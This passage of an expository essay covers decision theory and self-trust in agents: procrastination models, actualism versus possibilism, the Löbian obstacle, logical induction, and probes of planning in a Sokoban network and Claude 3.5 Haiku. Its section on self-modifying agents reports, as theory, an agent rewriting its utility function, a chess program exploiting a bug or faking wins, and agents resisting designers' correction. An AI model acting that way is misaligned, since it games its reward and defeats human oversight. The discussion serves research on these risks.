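Edward McClennen argued in 1990 for a further possibility, resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer something else. On Saturday 1, the naive woman and a resolute woman both plan to write on Saturday 2, but only the resolute woman does.

A correct forecast can also make things worse. Suppose the woman has one free cinema ticket for the same four Saturdays, and halves later pleasures as she halved later costs. If she is naive, she skips the first two films because she expects to wait for the best one, then gives in and sees the third. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would give in on Saturday 3. Knowing that, she would take the second film, worth 5, because the third would seem worth only 4 to her on Saturday 2. Expecting this, she takes the first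 film, worth 3, because the second seems worth only 2.5 to her on Saturday 1.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's other example is a paper due by the end of the weekend. Writing it on Friday, Saturday or Sunday brings a later reward of 12, 18 or 18 and an immediate loss of 3, 8 or 13, so Saturday is the best day. A sophisticated writer sees that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse paper on Friday to prevent this. The results of the three examples, with nothing halved, are as follows.

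| Agent | Cost of the report | Value of the film | Net value of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Resolute | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Unbiased | 3 | 13 | 10 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when costs are immediate, sophisticated agents always do at least as well as naive ones. This guarantee does not hold when rewards are immediate, and even a slight present bias can then cause a sophisticated agent large losses.

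These agents need different self-models. The naive agent uses its present preferences as a model of its later ones, and in these examples that model is false. The sophisticated agent needs to forecast, for each later date, what it would do if it had not acted by then. The resolute agent doesn't need to forecast its later temptations, but it needs good reason to believe that it keeps its plans. If it is wrong about that, it will behave just like a naive agent.

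It is also unclear whether resoluteness is always rational. In a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes one day of illness, and the money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain by drinking. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't drink and so can't form the intention. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational agent would form the intention, collect the money and then drink. Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). Bratman takes the more moderate view that an agent should generally keep to a plan if it would later regret dropping it. This applies to the free cinema ticket but gives no reason to drink the toxin, since nobody regrets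 avoiding a pointless illness.

An agent that can't rely on its own resolve can remove the later choice in advance. Strotz's paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks to be tied up and tells his crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A less drastic method is a pension scheme that takes money from each month's pay and requires a month's notice to leave. For a robot, resolve and external constraint differ little, because its designer can write the commitment into the same program that makes the later choice.

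People seem to make little use of sophisticated choice. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* classified most of its experimental subjects as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated.

### Professor Procrastinate

The woman with the report has preferences that change over time. Philosophers have asked a similar question about agents who know what they ought to do and will fail to do it. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, made one such case famous, adapting an example by Holly Smith from 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. The entry only ranks the outcomes, but suppose they have these values:

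| What Procrastinate does | What happens to the student | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the comments | Gets a first-rate job | 10 |
| Declines | Gets weaker comments from someone else and a second-rate job | 4 |
| Accepts and never writes them | Gets no job | 0 |

Procrastinate can write the comments, but if she accepts, she will freely keep putting them off and never write them. Should she accept?

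Actualists say the agent should not accept. They judge an option by what would happen if she took it, and accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0, while declining would lead to one worth 4. Possibilists say she should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to her and she has no excuse for not completing it. Both sides agree about what she can and will do, but they disagree about whether her future failure should count when she decides what she ought to do now.

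The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to disaster. If the worst outcome were worth −1,000 instead of 0, possibilists would still say that she ought to accept. Christopher Woodard gives a case in which nobody else is affected. A nervous flyer considers buying a plane ticket, although he won't board the plane. It is hard to believe that he ought to buy it. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to buy the ticket and board, and a conditional one to save his money if he isn't going to board. They can also advise Procrastinate to decline without accepting that she ought to. Fred Feldman compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, one should tell him to turn left, but that doesn't make left the right way to turn. (The contrarian robot would need the same treatment.)

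Actualism faces the objection that it lets agents use forecasts of their own bad conduct as an excuse. Procrastinate has no duty to help the student, only because she is unreliable, while a more conscientious colleague would have that duty. In a more extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualists seem committed to saying that he ought to kill one person today, because otherwise he would choose to kill ten tomorrow.

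An agent that takes its own failings into account is sometimes required to do more, and sometimes less. Suppose Apathetic Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people should give much more. He would rather play video games. Possibilists allow him to play, because he could play tonight and still give tomorrow, but actualists require him to read, because otherwise he won't give.

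Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they hold that Procrastinate has two duties. If the options are accepting and declining, she ought to decline. If the options are whole courses of action, she ought to accept and write. She can't do both, which seems to refute their view. They answer, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that the duty to decline depends on the fact that she wouldn't write. If she did accept and write, that would no longer be true, and she would have done everything she ought. A drawback of their view is that someone can have a duty to accept and write without having a duty to accept.

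A middle position, called securitism, treats something as fixed only if it is not now up to the agent. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman count a course of action as securable for an agent if it can now form an intention that would lead it to carry out the whole course. Procrastinate's forecast that she won't write the comments is therefore no excuse for declining if a firm decision today would lead her to write them. But if nothing she could intend today would make any difference, she should treat tomorrow's lapse as she would treat a colleague's, and decline.

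This rule seems the most useful for an agent that has to plan. It doesn't let an agent escape a duty just by planning to neglect it, but critics object that it still excuses agents whose bad character is beyond their present control. Timmerman (2019), in *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, prefers to use possibilism to determine which acts are right and actualism to guide the agent's decisions. A robot with a poor record of arriving on time would then decline urgent jobs for now, while its engineers still treat the lateness as a fault to repair. If they didn't, the robot could go on declining those jobs forever and never collect any evidence that it had improved, like the version of Self-AIXI that never jumps into the water.

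The philosophers' example also assumes there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do, whereas a real agent usually has only a probability. If she thinks she would write the comments with probability p, accepting has an expected value of 10p, which beats declining when p is above 0.4. Because p concerns a later choice, she can use it even if Levi is right that agents can't assign probabilities to the choice they are now making.

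### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can change its own program must forecast how the modified agent would act. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing such changes. In their model, an action can change the agent's policy as well as its utility function, which gives each history a score from 0 to 1.

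Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the ones it will have after the action. Let h be the history once the agent has acted and received its next percept, V the value of continuing from h, and γ the discount factor. The value of an action is then the expected value of one of these sums:

- Hedonistic agent: u′(h) + γV(h, π)
- Ignorant agent: u(h) + γV(h, π)
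- Realistic agent: u(h) + γV(h, π′)

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step with their present utility function, but only the realistic agent accounts for changes in its policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot's work scores 0.6 at every step, and γ is 0.9. If the robot carries on as it is, the total value is 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The robot then discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that scores everything at 1. If it used the command, it would do one more step of useful work and then stand idle, and its present function scores idleness at 0.

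| Agent | Value of carrying on | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for the hedonistic agent, switching to a function that always gives 1 is an optimal policy, whatever the world is like. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to make this change, after which it has no reason to play well. At worst, such an agent would act only to keep itself running and collecting its scores.

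The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two policies do the same thing in the world and differ only in how they change the agent, it gives them the same value. It might therefore install a program that wrecks it.

A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to its policy. Suppose a new policy would choose badly after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so it expects the new policy to do worse overall than its current one and won't switch. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Unlike in Hibbard's proof, the agent can break ties in any way, and its actions will still be just as good by its original standard.

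The ignorant agent makes much the same mistake as the naive woman, since both expect a later self to act on their present preferences. The realistic agent is sophisticated and agrees with the actualists, because it judges a change by what it would do afterward.

The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches by its own choices, so the new policy may behave badly in others. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. It doesn't stop the chess program from tampering with the board display so that it appears to win. An agent that protects its utility function will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken one. A realistic agent may also remove its own random exploration, because exploration usually lowers its expected score. That would undo the repair that Kim and Lee made to Self-AIXI.

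### How much detail the forecast needs

On Saturday 2, the woman with the report needs to know only whether she would write it the following week. She doesn't need to predict what she will think about that morning or how she will talk herself out of it. Procrastinate needs to know whether p is above 0.4, and whether anything he could decide today would raise it. A more exact figure would help either of them only if it changed the answer.

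A robot considering a new control program needs less detail to reject it than to accept it. One coarse fact can be enough for rejection, such as that the program would leave the robot standing idle. To accept the program with the assurance that the theorem gives, the robot would have to know that the program chooses well after every percept it might receive, because a single bad choice in a rare situation would make the change a mistake.

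## How can an agent trust future reasoning that it cannot foresee?

An agent can rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet if it knows enough about how it will reach them. At two o'clock, for example, the warehouse robot can decide to take whatever route its planner recommends at 2:54. By then the planner will have newer reports about the aisles and will have computed for nearly an hour longer. At two, the robot can't list what the planner will conclude, because if it could, it wouldn't need to wait.

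People who build a machine that reasons better than they do are in the same position. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and *Vingean reflection* points out that this justified the more abstract belief that it was trying to win. The title means reasoning about a system, perhaps one's own later self, whose exact outputs one can't predict. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than himself.

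*New report* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) introduces a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can trust future reasoning that it cannot foresee. They argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected value, is a poor guide here because it works out every later choice in advance. They therefore study agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. A successor can be a new machine, a new program or the same agent an hour later. These differences matter little for an embedded agent, since its future self is just another part of its environment (Demski and Garrabrant).

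### The obstacle for agents that demand proof

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs. Suppose a robot's goal G is that nobody in the warehouse gets hurt. The robot takes an action only if its formal system T proves that taking the action will achieve G. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system, but has more time to look for proofs.

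Let S(b) be the statement "if the successor takes action b, then G will hold". The robot can't go through the successor's actions one by one, so it has to give a general proof that S(b) is true for every b. It might reason as follows.

1. The successor takes b only if T proves S(b). The robot can prove this from the successor's program.
2. If T proves S(b), then S(b) is true.
3. So if the successor takes b, G will hold.

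Step 2 is the problem. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S(b), then S(b) is true" only if it can also prove S(b) itself. To use step 2 for every action, the robot would need a proof of S(b) for every action, including unsafe ones such as driving into a crowd. If it had all those proofs, it wouldn't need to trust the successor. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and it applies even if the successor is an exact copy of the robot.

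The obstacle arises when the robot must approve the successor's reasoning in advance. Once the successor has found a proof of S(b), the robot can check it line by line without assuming that T is reliable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) therefore suggests letting the successor think but not act. For example, the robot's new planner could propose routes while the old control program still controlled the motors. This is safer, but the robot would have to check every proposal, and some proofs may be too long to check in time.

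Another remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₁₀. A robot that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten replacements, the last robot uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. Each robot can also prove less than the one before it, although the replacements were meant to be improvements.

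Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue such a sequence forever while keeping every agent's system at or above a chosen strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency* calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

Unlimited trust would cause a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot has to recharge eventually and may wait as long as it can prove that it will recharge later. If it could prove that its own proofs are reliable, it could reason that a minute from now it will either recharge or have a proof that it will do so later. Either way it will recharge, so it can wait. The same argument works every minute after that, so the robot never recharges, even though it had proved that it would. An agent therefore needs enough trust in its future reasoning to hand over a task, but not so much that it hands the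 task over forever.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the obstacle these robots face also arises in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which researchers use in game theory, computer science and philosophy. Löb's theorem follows once an agent can form self-referential sentences and meets three conditions: it believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes everything its logic proves, and whenever it believes something, it believes that it does. Logics of knowledge also have the basic principle that whatever the agent knows is true. Together with Löb's theorem, that principle makes every statement provable, including false ones. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this result, though any such logic has to give up at least one of the usual principles.

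Engineers can avoid part of the problem by proving only that a system keeps certain properties, such as never exceeding a speed limit, whatever changes it makes to itself. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposed making such proofs possible by having the system accept only changes that come with proofs of their own. If the program that checks these proofs stays fixed, the system never has to approve a replacement for it.

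Coding agents that edit their own programs mostly rely on tests rather than proofs, and keep the versions that score well on programming benchmarks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues point out that a version's score can be a poor guide to how well it will improve itself further, so they judge it partly by how its descendants perform. This method doesn't require proving or predicting anything about the code a version will write, but it provides evidence only after the descendants exist.

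### Beliefs as market prices

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid the obstacle. The agent still needs a way to assign probabilities to facts it hasn't had time to work out, including facts about itself. The most developed method is logical induction, discussed earlier as a basis for choosing actions.

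The inductor's probabilities work like Ramsey's betting rates. Every day the inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. The traders can buy or sell shares at that price, and each share pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a logical inductor as a system that prices sentences so that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. If the price of some sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could gain 20 cents each time by buying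 at 40 and selling at 60. Every price in a logical inductor must therefore eventually settle.

The same reasoning shows how an inductor can become confident in sentences before its theorem prover proves them. Suppose that for each map in an endless list of warehouse maps, the sentence "the route planner eventually finishes on this map" is provable, but the proofs are very long. If the inductor kept pricing new sentences at 50 cents, a trader could keep buying them and collect a dollar each time a proof came in. So the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, even if its proof takes another thousand days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy and his colleague Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before checking it.

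The algorithm finds prices that no trader can exploit by working out in advance how the traders would respond to any prices it might set, then choosing prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided that small price changes cause only small changes in each trader's orders.

### What a logical inductor can know about itself

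Because the inductor is a program, some of the sentences it assigns probabilities to are about its own probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three main results about such sentences.

The first theorem concerns introspection. Suppose an efficient program can write out a list of sentences, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price of the nth sentence, φₙ, on day n. If this price is clearly between 0.6 and 0.8, the inductor gives a price close to 1 to the sentence "my price for φₙ today is between 0.6 and 0.8". If it is clearly outside that range, the inductor gives that sentence a price close to 0. The errors and the margin needed for "clearly" both shrink towards zero over time. The theorem gives no guarantee when the price is almost exactly 0.6 or 0.8, and this exception keeps the result free of contradiction.

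The second result, paradox resistance, covers the boundary case. Let χₙ be the sentence "my price for this sentence on day n is below 0.8". A price of 1, meaning the inductor is certain that χₙ is true, would make χₙ false, and a price of 0, meaning it is certain that χₙ is false, would make χₙ true. The traders push the price to somewhere in between.

1. Suppose the price is 0.7 on infinitely many days. On each of those days χₙ is true, so a trader can buy a share for 70 cents, wait until the theorem prover has worked out that day's price, and collect a dollar. It gains 30 cents each time, without limit.
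2. Suppose the price is 0.9 on infinitely many days. On those days χₙ is false, so a trader can sell shares for 90 cents and never has to pay anything back.
3. The same argument works for any price that stays a fixed distance from 0.8, however small. So the price tends to 0.8.

The sentence is still true on days when the price is just below 0.8 and false on other days. But the price gets so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can exploit the difference. To such a trader, χₙ looks about 80 percent likely to be true. If it looked likelier, buying would be profitable and the price would rise. The contrarian program that consulted a reflective oracle behaved similarly, but it had real randomness, whereas the inductor's prices only look random because they are too hard to predict.

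The third result is about later beliefs. An agent's present probability for a statement should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If the robot is sure that tomorrow it will be convinced that charger 2 is broken, it should be convinced today. Logical inductors come to meet this condition, but meeting it isn't enough for an agent to trust its later beliefs. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.5 to φ, the statement "the route through aisle 6 is fastest", and is sure that its later self will get the answer backwards, giving φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as today's, yet the robot would do best to avoid whichever route its later self recommends.

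Trust requires something closer to

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If the robot learned that its later probability for φ will be above 0.95, it would now give φ a probability of at least 0.95, even if it had previously thought φ unlikely. It can then agree at two o'clock to follow the 2:54 recommendation without knowing which route that will be.

This condition is slightly too strong. Let φ be "my later price for this sentence is below p". If the later price is above p, φ is false, so the right probability for it now is 0. An agent that learns exactly what its later self will believe can sometimes do better than that later self. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the information. They replace the condition "P_later(φ) > p" with a weight w, which is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and rises evenly in between. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a later price of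 0.953 gets a weight of 0.3. Their self-trust theorem is that, with an error that tends to zero,

E_now[1(φ) × w] ≥ p × E_now[w].

Here E_now is the expected value calculated from today's prices, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it isn't. Dividing both sides by E_now[w] gives the blurred form of the earlier condition. The self-referential sentence no longer causes a problem, because its later price hardly exceeds p, so both sides are close to zero.

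An inductor can trust its theorem prover in a similar way. It becomes confident that the prover won't reach a contradiction within a million steps, or any other number of steps that a program can compute, but it never becomes certain that the prover will never reach one. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, shows how this can affect self-trust, using an inductor for arithmetic that sets all its prices to 0 if it ever finds a contradiction. Arithmetic is consistent, so this never happens, and the price of an obvious truth such as "0 = 0" tends to 1. But the inductor can't rule out a contradiction, so the final price it expects for "0 = 0" stays below 1. It trusts its prices on any given later day more than the values they will settle at. Garrabrant asked whether some other inductor could avoid this, and a reader's attempt to construct one contained a mistake.

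None of these theorems gives a date by which the prices will be good. On any given day, the price of a particular sentence could be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on real problems, and it can't decide which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A robot that needs a route in fifty-four minutes can't use such a guarantee. The theorems do establish that self-trust without certainty is consistent, even for an agent that can form paradoxical sentences about itself.

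### Expecting to forget, expecting to be drugged

Philosophers had already asked when people should trust their later beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle he called Reflection:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes the reflection principle as the idea that agents should treat their future selves as experts. An agent's current probability for a claim should therefore equal the expected value of its later probability for that claim.

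If an agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, its current probability for a claim automatically equals the probability it expects to have later. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.3 probability that aisle 6 is blocked, and is about to get a camera report that is right 90 percent of the time. The report will be "blocked" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the robot's probability will then rise to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. Otherwise it will fall to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05. Weighted by the probability of each report, these average to 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.3, the same as now.

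The best-known counterexamples to Reflection involve changes of belief that aren't learning. In one, from William Talbott, a woman is certain that she had spaghetti for dinner tonight. She also knows that in a year she will have forgotten, and will give it a probability of 0.1 because she has spaghetti about one night in ten. Reflection would require her to give it 0.1 now. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who learns that she will take it and become 99 percent sure that she can fly shouldn't become 99 percent sure of it today. Van Fraassen (1995) compares his critics' examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens.

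Van Fraassen defended Reflection with an argument about bets. The woman will pay up to a dollar tonight for a bet that pays a dollar if she had spaghetti. In a year she will sell the same bet for 10 cents. Anyone who knows this can take 90 cents from her. But she loses the money because she forgets, which she could prevent by writing down what she ate, so the loss doesn't show that she should doubt her dinner tonight. Briggs points out that a similar argument about bets supports the standard rule for learning from evidence, so if the argument fails for Reflection, that rule may need another defence.

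A natural response is to limit the principle to good changes of belief. Spohn does this in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* and adds a second principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. Roughly, after such a change, an agent should defer to its earlier beliefs. If the robot is due for a memory reset at 2:30, it should save its route before then and rely on the saved route afterwards.

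Reflection can also be too strong for an agent that learns properly but isn't sure what its evidence supports. *Evidence* argues that an agent obeying Reflection could hardly have this kind of doubt, though the doubt is usually reasonable. The paper proposes Trust instead, an inequality much like the one for logical inductors: given that the evidence supports a claim to at least some degree, the claim is at least that likely. The paper connects Trust to I. J. Good's 1967 result that an agent can expect free evidence to improve its choices, or at least not make them worse. So if the robot trusts its later evidence in this sense, it has good reason to wait for the camera before choosing a route.

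The self-trust theorem is about the prices that a logical inductor's program would produce if it ran correctly. Those prices change only through further calculation and proof, not through anything like forgetting or drugs. If a falling box damages the robot's processor at 2:40, the number in its memory at 2:54 may differ from the price the program should have produced, and the theorem gives no reason to trust it. To trust that number, the robot needs ordinary evidence about its hardware.

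### From trusted beliefs to trusted choices

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still want to change how it will act on them. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another, or its own later self, if it would not choose to modify the other given the chance. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent never has a motive to change it, so the property repeats over time like the tiles on a floor.

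Demski and colleagues study updateless agents, which choose the action they would have committed to before making their observations. The first version they consider picks its whole policy at once. If its reward depends only on what it does, not on how its program is written, this agent never gains by rewriting itself, since it could have picked the better policy to begin with. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent works out all its choices in a single calculation and so never has to trust any later reasoning.

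The second version chooses each action separately, at the time it has to act, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other press is red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so it chooses red whenever q is above two-thirds. Such an agent might well want to rewrite its program to always choose green.

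Demski and colleagues prove that if problems of this kind don't arise, the second version has no motive to rewrite itself either. The agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same decision rule. But the theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and can't lead to further modifications. The agent must also know the exact value of its later choice, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

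*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent may underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε, rewriting itself can look better by at most the same ε. For this apparent advantage to disappear, the agent would have to learn to make ε tend to zero for all modifications at once, but it may have little experience of most of them.

Demski and colleagues want to base such results on logical induction, which would let the agent be uncertain about its own reasoning, but they haven't yet proved a tiling theorem for that case. *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes related work on when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI.

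All the theorems in *Understanding Trust* also assume that the agent judges its present and later choices by the same utility function. When goals can change, accurate beliefs aren't enough to justify trust. The woman who had to write a report on one of four Saturdays could trust her later self completely about how long the report would take and which films were showing, but she still had good reason not to let her later self choose the Saturday.

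## Do trained networks represent their own future actions?

Some trained networks represent their own future actions. Researchers have found internal states that encode moves or words several steps ahead, and have changed those moves or words by editing the states. Nobody designed these networks to store plans in a particular place, as a programmer does with the intentions in a BDI system, so researchers have to search for the plans among thousands of unlabelled numbers.

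### Reading the activations and changing them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer computes along the way are its activations. Suppose a trained network controls the warehouse robot, and an engineer wants to know whether its activations at two o'clock already encode which charger it will use at three. She records the activations on many afternoons, notes where the robot later charged, and fits a simple formula that predicts the charger from the activations. Such a formula is called a linear probe. It gives each possible answer k a score

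score(k) = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where the g's are the activations and the w's are weights that the probe has learned for k. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. If the probe also predicts well on afternoons it wasn't fitted to, the activations at two contain information about the robot's later choice.

The probe's success proves little by itself. The activations probably encode the battery level and the robot's position, and these may be enough to predict which charger the robot will choose even if the network hasn't yet selected one. The engineer can partly check for this by fitting a second probe to the network's raw input. If that probe does nearly as well, the first may be computing the prediction from this information instead of reading a choice already encoded in the network. The network may also never use the information the probe finds.

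In the second test, the engineer intervenes by adding the weights for charger 1 to the activations at two o'clock, then watches where the robot goes at three. If it goes to charger 1, the activations she changed can affect the later choice. She should also try random changes of the same size, because a large enough disturbance of any kind might send the robot somewhere else.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

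Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both tests to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to push four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

The network is a DRC, a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, so its designers gave it no model of the game for trying out moves in advance. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. DRC networks solve more levels when they get extra time before moving, which suggests that they plan, but good rules of thumb might have the same effect.

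Bush and colleagues probed for two facts about each square:

- Agent approach direction: from which side the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does.
- Box push direction: in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each label has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on the rest of the game, so the researchers could fill it in only after the game ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 games, with about 107,000 board positions, and tested them on 1,000 games from a separate set of levels. The input to the smallest probes was only the 32 numbers for the square in question.

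For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. To score high for "up", a probe must usually be right when it answers "up" and must find most of the squares where "up" is correct. The ranges below are the F1 scores across the four directions, using activations from the second layer.

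| What the probe reads | Box pushes | Agent's approach |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |
| Activations for one square | 0.91–0.93 | 0.82–0.83 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the board | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Activations for a 3 × 3 patch | 0.93–0.94 | 0.86–0.87 |

The single-square comparison is a little unfair to the board probes, since the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about the rest of the game. But the board probes still perform much worse than the activation probes when given nine squares, even though the activation probes improve little with the extra eight.

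The researchers also looked for a timetable of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained larger probes to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead from all of a layer's activations, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network's plan is therefore more like a map with arrows than a timetable, whereas the robot's charging reservation has a time but no route.

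When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows after each update, they saw routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, until they met. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down into a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few updates, the plan switched to a longer route. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then reassigned one. When they built a wall across a planned route during play, the new plan went around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. The researchers conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching, which would make it like Bratman's bold agents.

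These are selected examples from hand-made levels, so they don't show how often the network revises its plans. The evidence that its plans improve when it has more time before acting is better. In 1,000 games, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it could act, and the decoded plans became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra updates. During training, the network began to encode plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from such pauses.

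For the interventions, the team designed levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent had to walk to the part of the board that held the boxes, and in the other, it had to push a box to a target. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

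| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The results with random weights varied widely between sets of weights. The box result in layer 1 is the least convincing. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed to the long route, although they had marked only its start. This suggests that the network built a new plan around the edit.

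Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same type without relying on probes. They found individual channels, each with one number per square, that directly represent movement in one direction. They also found the weights that extend a route from one square to the next. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

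Taufeeque and colleagues also show that probes can be misleading. In 10,000 positions, they tried to make the network choose a different next move. For box movement, editing the channels worked 86 percent of the time and using a probe worked 83 percent. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53 percent and 21 percent. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the agent's movement channels often failed too, because those channels affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a box. This probably also explains why Bush and colleagues were much more successful at changing the agent's route, since the agent in their levels was still walking to the boxes and wasn't pushing anything yet.

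### Rhymes that a language model prepares in advance

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line limits how the second can end.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to break the model's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line ended in "a powerful habit".

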